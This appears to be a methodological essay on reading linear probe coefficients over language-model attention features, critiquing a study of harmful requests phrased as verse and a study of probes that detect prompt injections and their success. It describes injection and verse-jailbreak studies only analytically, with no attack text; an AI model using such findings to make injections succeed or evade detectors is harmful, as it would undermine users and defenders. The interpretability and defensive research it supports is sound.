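Without a penalty, a direction with tiny variance can get a large weight from a slight covariance with the target. Suppose two directions have variances of 1 and 0.001, and each has a covariance of 0.01 with the target. Their weights are 0.01 and 10. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.009 and 0.099, so the second is about 11 times the first instead of 1,000 times.

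Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's birth years from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component along the probe's direction in the state for one person's name with the component from another person's state. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade of birth.

| Direction | Squared error of the probe | Squared error after the swap |
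|---|---|---|
| Regression without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| L2, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe fits the birth years best, but swapping along its direction gives an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the state unchanged. The penalised probe fits worse, but swapping along its direction roughly halves the error. Its direction is 26° from the one trained directly on interventions, compared with 85° for the unpenalised probe. Increasing the penalty beyond a certain strength makes the interventions less successful again.

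A probe's accuracy on new data does not always show whether intervening along its direction will have an effect. It did for birth years, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new data. In a second experiment, with a small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted new data about ten times better than the penalised one, but intervening along its direction still had almost no effect.

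An L2 penalty on raw activations suppresses directions with little variance. This possible reason to favour raw features does not carry over easily to the poetry study, where the spread of the attention features depends partly on how researchers built them, including how many layers they averaged and how many tokens each group contains. A small spread may therefore be weak evidence of whether the model uses the underlying attention.

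Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one that gives the most successful interventions. They chose the penalty and measured its success on the same data, so the errors they report may be somewhat too low. Their theory covers only regression on continuous targets. They suggest extending both the theory and their method of choosing the penalty to logistic probes, the kind used in the poetry and injection studies.

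## What a coefficient does and does not say about its feature

A feature can have a large coefficient without differing between the classes, even when the features are standardised and the penalty is well chosen, because the probe may use it only to remove noise from another feature. A feature that is higher in verse can also have a coefficient that points towards prose. This is a problem for the injection study, which names attention heads after the signs of their coefficients.

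### A feature that only removes noise

Suppose a signal s differs between verse and prose, while a nuisance d varies from prompt to prompt in the same way in both. The probe receives two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best combination is x₁ − x₂, which equals s, so the ideal coefficients are proportional to (1, −1). The second feature's coefficient is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the feature has the same distribution in verse and prose. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

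Including x₂ does improve the probe. Suppose s and d are normally distributed within each class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the class means of s are 2 apart. Then x₁ alone has an AUC of 0.74, x₂ alone has 0.5, and the two together reach 0.92. The large coefficient correctly reflects how useful x₂ is to the probe, but it does not mean that verse and prose differ in x₂.

With attention features, d can be anything that raises or lowers attention to all token groups at once. For example, when heads attend more to the words already generated, less attention remains for every group in the prompt. The numbers below are invented.

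| Prompt | Figurative language | Function words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, little attention on the prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Verse, much attention on the prompt | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Prose, little attention on the prompt | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prose, much attention on the prompt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

No threshold on attention to figurative language separates verse from prose perfectly, but a threshold on that attention minus the attention to function words does. A probe would therefore give function words a large coefficient pointing towards prose, even though their attention weights are the same in both formats.

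In the plot from Sorokoletova and colleagues' poetry study, function words have the largest coefficients after punctuation, and these coefficients point towards prose. The plot alone cannot show whether Qwen3-14B attends more to function words in prose or whether the probe uses them to cancel shared variation.

### From coefficients to patterns

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for classifiers trained on brain recordings. They distinguished filters from patterns. A filter, such as a probe's coefficients, extracts a signal from the features, while a pattern describes how the features change when the signal changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to neural networks.

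For a probe with coefficients w and output z, and with Σ as the covariance matrix of the features, the pattern is:

a = Σw / Var(z)

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the two-feature example, the output is s. Its covariance with x₁ is Var(s) and its covariance with x₂ is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0).

Fel and colleagues show that for two classes of equal size, the pattern of the label is the difference between the class means, up to scale. The best least-squares filter is that difference multiplied by the inverse of Σ. In general, the pattern and the filter have the same direction only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) derive a matching result for logistic regression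 when the features are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes.

The formula for a uses the probe's output, not the true label, so it can go wrong when a strong penalty prevents a good fit. Suppose s has a standard deviation of 0.01 and d of 0.02, and the probe has 1,918 training prompts. If the effect is small, the ratios between the two features, in their original units, are approximately:

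| Probe | Coefficient of x₂ / coefficient of x₁ | Pattern of x₂ / pattern of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1.00 | 0 |
| L2, C = 1, standardised features | −1.00 | 0.01 |
| L2, C = 1, raw features | −0.16 | 0.77 |

On raw features, the penalty keeps the probe from subtracting most of the nuisance, so its output is proportional to s + 0.84d. Because x₂ varies with this output, it gets a large entry in the pattern. The class means of x₂ are equal whatever the probe does, so the difference between class means is a safer choice than the formula, and it is easier to compute.

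The poetry study's plot comes from a probe with the settings in the last row. If its features resemble this example, suppression has only a small effect on the plot. Refitting the probe on standardised features would make suppression stronger, and its coefficients would be hard to interpret without the class differences beside them.

### What patterns leave out

Mauri and colleagues object that a pattern can fail to show which features a classifier ignores. They trained two linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. One could use only a block around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's error, and their patterns looked very similar, even in regions that one of the models never used. The formula depends on the coefficients only through the predictions,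 so two models that predict almost the same ages have almost the same pattern.

The objection is decisive if the goal is to explain how the classifier works. In a deployed injection detector, for example, only heads with non-zero coefficients can change the decision. But researchers who use a probe to study a language model usually want to know how the model's attention differs between two kinds of input. For them, a pattern should include any head whose attention differs, even if the probe ignored it.

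Patterns also reflect confounds such as prompt length. The verse prompts are longer, so the pattern would show less attention per token in verse even if format had no other effect.

Mauri and colleagues include known confounders in their model of each feature. For the poetry data, researchers could fit:

log xⱼ = m + a × verse + c × log(length) + noise

The variable verse is 1 for verse prompts and 0 for prose prompts. If a head always gives 60% of its attention to the prompt, its mean weight is 0.6 divided by the prompt's length, so c is −1 and a is 0. The adjustment requires verse and prose prompts of similar length, because otherwise the data cannot separate a from c.

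Another way to control for confounds is to use pairs that differ in only one respect. Fel and colleagues estimated the direction for an image's background from 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water. Pairing the verse and prose versions of a request is a weaker form of this design, because taking the difference within each pair removes the effect of the request's topic but not that of length or DeepSeek-R1's style. The poetry study has no such pairs for response safety, because each prompt has only one answer.

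### Evidence from trained networks

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how much coefficients and patterns differ in direction in language models. Their probes predict whether a hidden state from step-by-step reasoning leads to the right answer when inserted into a second run. They compared the two directions for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fold each time, and recorded the cosine similarity of the least similar pair.

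| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference between class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Coefficients and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of coefficient vectors | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair of patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of about 73° and 77°. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so at these angles the coefficients are still related to the pattern, but they are a poor guide to how the two kinds of state differ.

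The patterns were also much more stable than the coefficients. This is plausible because a class mean is a simple average, whereas the coefficients also depend on the correlations among thousands of dimensions. The five training sets overlap heavily, so the patterns and the coefficients would probably both be less stable across entirely new questions.

These results come from hidden states, and attention features may behave differently. Repeating the comparison for the 72 poetry features would require only the stored features and labels, with no new runs of Qwen3-14B.

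Fel and colleagues provide evidence that the choice between a probe's direction and the difference between class means matters for interventions. They trained an image model to classify birds using data in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. To keep the model from relying on the background, they penalised it when its classification depended on a direction that represented the background. The difference between class means worked better for this purpose than the directions of the probes they tested, and results improved steadily as they moved from the probe's direction towards the difference between means.

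The two-feature example helps explain why. Removing the filter direction (1, −1) from the features leaves s/2 + d in both, so a new probe can still detect the signal. Removing the pattern direction (1, 0) leaves 0 in the first feature and d in the second, so neither contains the signal.

This also fits Emneby and colleagues' finding that stronger L2 penalties, up to a point, made interventions more successful, because stronger penalties turn the coefficients towards the pattern. Neither experiment involved attention weights, and a direction that works for an intervention in one layer may not be the one the model uses elsewhere.

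### Features that sum to 1

Some coefficients have no unique value, even with unlimited data. Qin and colleagues divide each head's attention into shares for structural tokens, instructions and data, which always add up to 1. If a probe used all three shares, adding a constant to their coefficients and subtracting it from the intercept would leave every prediction unchanged:

(b − c) + (w₁ + c)S_spec + (w₂ + c)S_ins + (w₃ + c)S_data = b + w₁S_spec + w₂S_ins + w₃S_data

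Here S_spec is the share for structural tokens. The following three probes are therefore equivalent:

| Intercept | Structural tokens | Instructions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

For a head with attention shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, all three sets of coefficients give log-odds of 0.7, although the coefficient for instructions is positive in two sets and zero in the third. Only the differences between coefficients are meaningful. In all three sets, moving attention from data to instructions raises the log-odds by 3 per unit of attention.

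The usual reading of a coefficient also breaks down, because one share cannot rise while the other two stay fixed.

A penalty selects one of the equivalent versions, but for reasons unrelated to the model. If the penalty applies to the raw shares and leaves out the intercept, L1 selects the first row, where the median coefficient is zero. L2 selects coefficients that sum to zero, here −0.33, 1.67 and −1.33. Someone who saw only the L1 version might conclude that attention to structural tokens is irrelevant, even though moving attention from those tokens to the instructions changes the log-odds.

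Leaving out one group solves the problem. The omitted group becomes the reference, and each remaining coefficient gives the effect of moving attention from the reference to that group. With structural tokens as the reference, the coefficients are 2 for instructions and −1 for data. With data as the reference, they are 3 for instructions and 1 for structural tokens. Both are correct, so a plot needs a label naming its reference group.

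Qin and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using a single ratio per head or, in their alternative, S_ins and S_data as separate features, with structural tokens as the implicit reference. The poetry features do not sum to 1, but they can still share variation that makes their coefficients hard to interpret.

All equivalent probes have the same pattern, since their predictions are identical. But patterns of attention shares are complicated to interpret because when a head's attention to data rises, its attention to something else must fall, even if the scores for those other tokens have not changed.

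### Heads named by sign

Qin and colleagues label each head by the sign of its coefficient. The feature is the attention competition ratio, which is high when a head attends mostly to the instructions and low when it attends mostly to the data.

| Probe | Negative coefficient | Positive coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection | Distracted head: attention shifts towards the data | Anchoring head: attention shifts towards the instructions |
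| Success of an injection | Hijacked head: attention shifts towards the injected content | Conflict-aware head: attention to the instructions is stronger, but the injection still succeeds |

These names are accurate only if the sign of a coefficient matches the direction in which the head's ratio changes, and the two can differ. Suppose the ratios of two heads are both lower when an injection succeeds, by 2 standard deviations for head A and 0.5 for head B. Within each class, the ratios are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The ideal coefficients per standard deviation are then −4.4 for A and +3.1 for B. Head B would be called conflict-aware even though it attends less to the instructions when the injection succeeds. Its coefficient is positive because it cancels variation that B shares with A.

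Such shared variation is likely in practice. If heads spread their attention fairly evenly, a longer data section lowers the ratio in many heads at once, whether or not the injection succeeds.

The risk is small for the presence probe. On summarisation with Mistral-Nemo, it uses seven heads, all with negative coefficients. If these heads' ratios are positively correlated, each ratio must be negatively related to the probe's output, because cancelling shared variation would require coefficients of both signs. The direction implied by the name "distracted" is therefore probably correct.

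A reader may still infer the wrong cause from a coefficient. An injection adds text to the data, so the ratio of attention on the instruction to attention on the instruction and data together would fall even in a head that attended evenly to every token. In such a head, 100 instruction tokens and 100 data tokens would give a ratio of 0.50, and adding 25 tokens of any kind to the data would lower it to 0.44. Comparing injected prompts with clean prompts lengthened by the same amount of harmless text would show how much of the shift is due to the injection's content.

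The names are less reliable for the success probe, which uses 149 heads with mixed signs in the same example. Either real conflict-aware heads or suppression could produce this mixture, and the coefficients are not enough to tell which.

Qin and colleagues call heads "silent" if neither probe gives them a non-zero coefficient. The name is also too strong, because a silent head may carry the same information as a selected one. They describe sparsity more carefully, saying that a non-zero coefficient means a head adds enough predictive evidence at the chosen penalty.

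Similarly, the finding that the two probes' coefficient vectors are nearly orthogonal does not mean that their outputs are uncorrelated. If one probe used only head A and the other only head B, their coefficient vectors would be exactly orthogonal, but their outputs would still have a correlation of 0.8 among prompts of the same class.

### The logit-shift score

To choose heads for a closer look, Qin and colleagues combine each coefficient with the difference between class means:

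scoreᵢ = wᵢ × (mean ratio in the positive class − mean ratio in the negative class) / σᵢ

The positive class is injected prompts for the presence probe and successful injections for the success probe. Because the probe uses standardised features, a head's score is its contribution to the gap between the two classes' average log-odds. In the two-head example, the scores are about 8.9 for A and −1.5 for B, for a total gap of 7.4.

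A negative score means that the coefficient has the opposite sign from the actual class difference. Counting the named heads with negative scores would therefore show how often a name gives the wrong direction.

Qin and colleagues plot the ratio's distribution for the head with the largest positive score in each probe. For sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B, these are head 23 in layer 18 for the presence probe and head 11 in layer 29 for the success probe. Both heads have negative coefficients and a lower ratio in the positive class. The plots are informative about these two heads, but they are not evidence that the names fit the other heads, because selecting for a large positive score guarantees that the signs agree.

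A head with a score near zero can still matter to the probe's performance. A pure suppressor, such as x₂ in the first example, has equal class means and therefore a score of exactly zero, but removing x₂ would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.74. A head's score also depends on which other heads the probe uses. With an L1 penalty, for example, one of two near-duplicate heads may get the whole score.

### Plots to ask for

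The most useful plot would have one point per feature, with the standardised coefficient on one axis and the difference between class means, in standard deviations, on the other. It would include features with a coefficient of zero.

| Coefficient | Class difference | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly non-zero | Same sign | The feature differs between the classes and helps the probe |
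| Clearly non-zero | Near zero | The feature mainly cancels variation in others |
| Clearly non-zero | Opposite sign | The coefficient's sign misrepresents how the feature differs |
| Zero | Large | Other features supply the same information, or the penalty is too strong |

For the poetry study, this plot would show whether attention to punctuation and function words differs between verse and prose. A second version would show how much of the difference remains after adjusting for prompt length. A heat map of the correlations between features within each class would also be useful, since suppression depends on those correlations.

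The injection study could include maps of the class differences across layers and heads alongside its maps of coefficients. Qin and colleagues conclude from the coefficients that early attention shifts reveal an injection's presence, while its success depends on more distributed patterns in later layers. If the class differences were equally large in other layers, the coefficient maps would mainly reflect how the elastic net selects heads. Distributions for a random sample of selected heads, including some with positive coefficients, would test the names more fairly than those for the two highest-scoring heads.

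## Reading coefficients when the signal is weak

The safety probes in the poetry study have AUCs of only about 0.7, but Sorokoletova and colleagues interpret the probes' coefficients. When the signal is this weak, chance can give many coefficients the wrong sign, especially on prose, where only 125 answers were unsafe. They observe that attention to the harmful payload matters most in both formats, which is more plausible than the sign changes they describe between verse and prose.

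### Trends in the safety coefficients

Each safety probe has 72 coefficients, 12 for each token group. Positive coefficients point towards a safe answer and negative ones towards an unsafe answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues call the analysis "less informative" than the one for format, but consider the relative trends meaningful.

| Token group | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful payload | Most important group | Most important group |
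| Function words | Second most important | Sign opposite to prose |
| Setup | Sign opposite to verse | Second most important |
| Figurative | Towards unsafe | Towards safe |
| Technical | Towards unsafe | Towards safe |
| Punctuation | Towards safe | Towards safe |

They also find that attention in the early phase of the answer is the most informative, as it was for detecting format. They don't report a total for each group's 12 coefficients or a test of whether a group's sign differs between the formats.

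### How often a sign would be wrong

The AUCs give a rough idea of how reliable individual signs can be. They correspond to a distance d between the average scores of safe and unsafe answers of about 0.78 standard deviations on prose and 0.83 on verse. Suppose the 72 features are independent and all contribute equally to this distance. The squares of their individual effects then add up to d², so each feature has an effect of d / √72. With n₁ safe and n₂ unsafe answers, the standard error of that effect is:

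√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

On prose, each effect is 0.092 standard deviations, and the standard error with 122 answers per class is 0.128. The effect is 0.72 standard errors, so its estimated sign would be wrong 24% of the time. On verse, the effect is 0.098 and the standard error is 0.058. The effect is 1.69 standard errors, so its estimated sign would be wrong about 5% of the time.

If every feature has the same true sign in both formats, the two probes' estimated signs for a feature differ only when exactly one probe gets the sign wrong. The probability of this is 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.76 × 0.05, or about 0.27, so about 19 of the 72 features would appear to change sign.

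This estimate is probably somewhat too high. A held-out AUC measures a probe with noisy coefficients, and the features may allow a better separation than such a probe achieves. For a simple probe that uses the difference between class means as its coefficients, the held-out distance is approximately:

d = δ² / √(δ² + 72v)

Here δ is the distance that the ideal coefficients would achieve, and v is the squared standard error of one feature's effect in the training data. Solving for δ gives 1.14 on prose and 0.96 on verse. The sign errors then fall to about 15% and 3%, and about 12 features would appear to change sign.

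If the signal were uneven, the strongest features would have more reliable signs and the others less reliable ones. If ten features accounted for the whole distance of 0.78 on prose, each would have the wrong sign only about 3% of the time. The remaining 62 would have no true effect, so their signs would be random in both formats, and about 31 of them would differ between formats.

### Sign changes in whole groups

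Sorokoletova and colleagues describe groups of features, whose totals are more reliable than single coefficients. If 12 independent features each have an effect of 0.72 standard errors in the same direction, their total effect is √12 × 0.72 = 2.5 of its own standard errors, and the estimated total would have the wrong sign only 0.6% of the time.

But the features in a group are probably correlated, because they measure attention to the same tokens in different phases and layers. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the individual effects were the same, the total would have an effect of 1.0 standard errors on prose. Its sign would be wrong 16% of the time on prose and 1% of the time on verse, so about one of the six groups would appear to change sign by chance.

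The poetry study reports that four groups change sign: function words, setup, figurative language and technical terms. If the groups were independent, the probability of four or more changes would be about 1% under these assumptions. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the changes if all the groups carry an equally strong signal that points the same way in both formats.

Chance explains the sign changes much better if most of the signal comes from the harmful payload. The signs of the other five groups would then be close to random, and at least four of the five would change between formats 19% of the time. It would also be unremarkable that punctuation has the same sign in both formats, because at least one of five random signs would match 97% of the time.

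A sign change can also come from suppression, where a probe uses one feature to cancel variation in another. If attention to function words and attention to the payload are correlated differently in verse and prose, the coefficient on function words can change sign even if their relation to safety is the same in both formats. Comparing the class means for safe and unsafe answers would help rule this out.

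The same group comes first in both formats, which would happen one time in six if all groups were equally likely to come first. This is only weak statistical evidence that the payload matters, but the finding is plausible because a model that carries out a request probably has to keep drawing on the passage that states it, while a model that refuses may need that passage less. However, the features cover the start of the answer, so this attention could also be a consequence of complying or refusing.

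### Sign errors and exaggerated effects

Statisticians have studied this problem in small experiments. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose asking what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times with the same design and a realistic true effect. They calculate three quantities:

- power: the probability that the estimate is statistically significant
- Type S error rate: the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign
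- exaggeration ratio: the average size of a significant estimate, divided by the true effect

For the evenly spread signal in the first calculation, with the usual 5% significance level, these are:

| | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| True effect in standard errors | 0.72 | 1.69 |
| Wrong sign, all estimates | 24% | 5% |
| Power | 11% | 39% |
| Wrong sign, significant estimates only | 3% | 0.03% |
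| Exaggeration ratio | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The Type S error rate is much lower than 24% on prose because an estimate with the wrong sign is rarely large enough to be significant. But the poetry study does not test the coefficients for significance, so a reader who interprets every bar in the plot faces the higher error rate.

Significant estimates have the right sign more often but are too large. On prose, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which is 2.7 times the assumed true effect. Picking out the tallest bar in a plot also overstates its effect. If all 72 features had the same true effect of 0.72 standard errors, the largest estimate would average about 3.1 standard errors, more than four times the true value. That feature would seem to dominate the plot even though all 72 mattered equally.

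Gelman and Carlin give an example with an even weaker signal. A study of voting preferences reported a difference of 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. Voters' preferences usually move little during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin consider 2 points the upper end of plausible true differences. If the true difference were 2 points, 24% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and the average significant estimate would be 9.7 times too large.

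They insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study, because an effect estimated from the same data adds no information. The calculation for the poetry study only partly meets this condition. The held-out AUC avoids the bias of picking the largest coefficients, but it comes from the same prompts, and the even spread across features is an assumption. The results therefore illustrate how large the errors could be, but they do not estimate the error rate of any particular coefficient.

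Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use Type S and Type M calculations himself, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's original article recommends the calculations before and after data collection. Gelman's reservation does not apply to the unconditional sign error, which needs no significance threshold.

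### Why the error bars are too short

The error bars in the plots of the safety coefficients show the standard deviation across five folds. Readers may mistake them for standard errors, which would be only about half as long.

Any two of the five training sets share 75% of their examples. If each example contributes about equally to a coefficient, the coefficients from two folds have a correlation of about 0.75. Let V be the variance that a fold's coefficient would have across entirely new datasets. The expected squared spread across the folds is then:

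V × (1 − 0.75) = V/4

The error bar, which is the spread across the five folds, is half of √V, the standard error of a single fold's coefficient. The average over the folds draws on all the data, so its standard error is slightly smaller, at √(0.8V). The error bar is therefore 56% of the average's standard error.

A coefficient two error bars from zero is thus only about 1.1 standard errors away. To cover a 95% confidence interval, the bars would have to extend 3.5 times as far in each direction. Overlap between training sets is a bigger problem for the coefficients than for accuracy because the coefficients depend only on the training data. Accuracy also varies with the test folds, which do not overlap.

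These figures are approximate. The L1 penalty can make a coefficient jump between zero and a sizeable value when a few examples change, which may increase the spread. The spread is also an imprecise estimate because it is based on only five values. On prose, bars based on a single balanced sample would leave out the variation from drawing different safe answers.

### Many features and few examples

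Small samples can also make coefficients too large on average, even if nobody selects the most striking ones. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression without a penalty when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of examples. They show that five examples per feature are not enough, although a common rule of thumb is that five or ten are sufficient.

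In simulations with 4,000 examples and 800 independent features, the estimated coefficients were about 1.5 times as large as the true ones. For features with no effect, the coefficients had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula. Tests of these features gave p-values below 5% in 10.8% of cases and below 0.1% in 0.63% of cases, so the smallest p-values were the least trustworthy.

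The prose safety probe has even fewer examples per feature:

| Probe | Training examples | Examples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Response safety, prose | 195 | 2.7 |
| Response safety, verse | 960 | 13 |
| Verse or prose | about 1,918 | 27 |

The coefficients are inflated because logistic regression makes them larger when the classes are easier to separate, and noise makes the training examples look easier to separate than new ones. Suppose 72 independent features contain no information about safety. In a training set of 195 answers, the random differences between the class means would still add up to a distance of about 1.2 standard deviations. A probe based on those differences would have an AUC of about 0.80 on its training data, higher than the 0.709 the real prose probe achieves on held-out answers.

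A related classifier, linear discriminant analysis, gives an idea of the scale. If the features are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes, its unpenalised coefficients are too large on average by a factor of:

(n − 2) / (n − p − 3)

With p = 72 features, the factor is 1.6 for the 195 prose answers and 1.08 for the 960 verse answers. The factor for logistic regression may be higher. Sur and Candès found 1.5 in simulations with a dataset size for which this formula gives 1.25, but their classes were much easier to separate than the safe and unsafe answers in the poetry study.

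All the probes in the poetry study have a penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and may more than cancel the inflation, but does not remove the noise. That extra variability can change both the order and the signs of the coefficients. The inflation alone would not change their order, because in Sur and Candès's theory it multiplies all the true coefficients by roughly the same factor.

### Comparing coefficients between verse and prose

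Even with unlimited data, the size of a logistic coefficient depends on what the probe leaves out. Suppose attention to the payload raises the log-odds of an unsafe answer by 1 per standard deviation in both formats. In verse, the outcome also depends on how obscure the metaphors are. If the probe has no feature for this, and obscurity is unrelated to attention, the coefficient becomes approximately:

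w / √(1 + 0.35s²)

Here w is the coefficient with obscurity held fixed, and s is the standard deviation of obscurity's effect on the log-odds. If w is 1 in both verse and prose, attention has the same effect on any given prompt. But if s is 2 in verse and 0 in prose, the coefficient without obscurity held fixed is 0.65 in verse and 1 in prose.

In linear regression, omitting a cause that is unrelated to the features leaves the coefficients unchanged on average. Logistic regression has no separate parameter for unexplained variation, so when more of the outcome is unexplained, the predicted probabilities become less extreme and all the coefficients shrink together.

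This shrinkage cannot reverse a sign, so it does not explain the sign changes in the poetry study. It also leaves the ranking of features within one format roughly intact, so it does not cast doubt on the finding that the payload ranks first within each format. But it makes it unsafe to conclude that a feature matters more in one format just because its coefficient is larger there.

Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the small safety coefficients to the weaker signal, but the smaller training sets may also contribute. They describe the refit on raw features only for the format plot. If they used the same settings for safety, the penalty would shrink coefficients more in the probes trained on less data. For a feature with a spread of 0.02 and a small effect, the penalty would leave about 16% of the effect in the format probe, 9% in the verse safety probe and 2% in the prose safety probe.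 The same underlying effect would then produce a bar eight times as tall for format as for safety on prose.

Standardising the features separately in each format creates another mismatch. Verse forms a compact cluster, so one standard deviation may be a smaller change in attention for verse than for the other format. Researchers should use the same unit for both formats and train both safety probes on the same number of answers with the same penalty.

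A single model of both formats can test directly for a difference:

log-odds = b + c × verse + w × x + v × verse × x

The variable verse is 1 for verse and 0 for prose, so the feature x has a coefficient of w in prose and w + v in verse. A non-zero v may reflect a difference in unexplained variation, but w and w + v can have opposite signs only if the relation changes direction. Showing a sign change therefore requires intervals for w and w + v that lie entirely on opposite sides of zero.

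### Do two probes use different features?

Sorokoletova and colleagues compare the non-zero coefficients of the format probe with those of the safety probes and conclude that the attention shifts behind the two labels are largely separate. They do not report how many features the probes share or how much overlap they would expect by chance.

The format probe keeps 39 of the 72 features. If a safety probe kept 20, two random selections of these sizes would share about 11 features on average (39 × 20 / 72), with a standard deviation of 1.9. An overlap of about 7 to 15 would therefore be compatible with chance. An overlap of 9 would leave more than half of the safety features outside the format probe, but it would not be evidence of separation. An overlap of 3 would be well below chance, although the two probes could still use the same information through different, correlated features.

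The sizes of the two selections in the injection study make it hard for any result to contradict the claim of separation. Two unrelated selections of 10 and 200 heads would share only about two heads on average and none about 15% of the time, so an overlap of zero would be unsurprising.

The different numbers of heads also largely explain why Qin and colleagues found nearly orthogonal coefficient vectors. Suppose all the non-zero coefficients within each probe have the same size. If k heads are shared and their signs agree, the cosine similarity between the vectors is:

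k / √(10 × 200)

With two shared heads, the cosine between the probes' coefficient vectors is 0.04, an angle of 87°. Even if the success probe used all of the presence probe's ten heads with the same signs, the cosine would be only 0.22, an angle of 77°. Coefficients of unequal size could give a larger cosine, but a small cosine is weak evidence that the probes rely on different mechanisms.

The overlap between two probes for the same label would be a useful baseline. Researchers could train two format probes on separate halves of the requests and count the features they share. If these probes share only half of their features, a similarly low overlap between a format probe and a safety probe would be little evidence of a difference between the labels. Such disagreement is realistic, since Cavus and colleagues found that the selected neurons changed substantially when they resampled the data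 for a single label.

Researchers could test predictions instead of counting heads. They could remove every head that the presence probe uses, along with any head strongly correlated with one of them, and train the success probe on the rest. If the success probe's AUC within each version of the developer's instructions stayed the same, predicting success would not require the information in the presence probe's heads. To find out whether those heads also carry information about success, researchers could train another success probe on them alone.

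### A procedure for weak signals

Plausible results can appear even when the relevant mechanism is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The study had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

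With 72 coefficients and no signal, about 3.6 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the threshold by 72 to correct for the number of tests would prevent most false findings, but on prose it would also miss almost every true effect. A feature with a true effect of 0.72 standard errors would pass the corrected threshold only about 0.4% of the time. Researchers therefore need to choose a few questions in advance, such as whether each of the six token groups helps to predict safety.

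The first step is to bootstrap over requests, as for the error bars on accuracy. On each sample, researchers refit both safety probes on standardised features and record each group's total coefficient. They can report an interval for each total and the share of samples in which it has the same sign. On prose, they must resample the unsafe answers as well as the safe ones. A sign that holds in only 75% of the samples should not support a conclusion about safety.

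Refits on shuffled labels show how large the coefficients become when there is no signal. Researchers record the largest absolute coefficient from each refit. A real coefficient whose absolute value exceeds 95% of these maxima is larger than noise usually produces. This comparison already accounts for the number of features because each maximum is taken over all 72 coefficients. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 shuffles are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, but testing six groups with a corrected threshold of 0.05 / 6 requires at least 119.

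Shuffling the labels removes the signal from every feature at once, so a significant result shows only that the data contain some signal, which the AUC has already established. Proving that the feature with the large coefficient is the source requires a test in which the other features keep their relation to the outcome.

Researchers can test how much the probe relies on a token group by removing the group's 12 features, retraining the probe and measuring how much the held-out AUC falls. They should also train a probe on those 12 features alone. If the harmful payload's features predict safety well alone but removing them doesn't lower the AUC, the other groups carry the same information. If they predict it poorly alone but removing them lowers the AUC, the probe may be using them to cancel variation in other features. Comparing the two results on the same folds is more informative than ranking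 the groups by the height of their bars in a coefficient plot.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which more data can reduce, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If attention to two token groups always rises and falls together, more prompts of the same kind will not show which group matters. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. Researchers could report, for example, that attention to payload and technical terms jointly predicts safety, without assigning the effect to either. New prompts in which the two vary separately could resolve the question.

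The final step is a replication on new data. The safety trends from the poetry study could serve as predictions: payload should be the most important group, punctuation should predict safe answers, and four groups should change sign between verse and prose. Random signs would match all four predicted changes one time in 16. Gelman and Carlin recommend preregistering replications by publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before looking at the new data.

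The replication would have to be much larger than the original study to determine the signs of individual features. An effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero to give 80% power. For the evenly spread signal, this would take about 3,300 verse prompts. On prose, it would take about 9,900 requests, even if the analysis used every safe answer, because only about one answer in ten is unsafe. Testing whole groups of features could take fewer prompts, depending on how strongly the features within a group are correlated.
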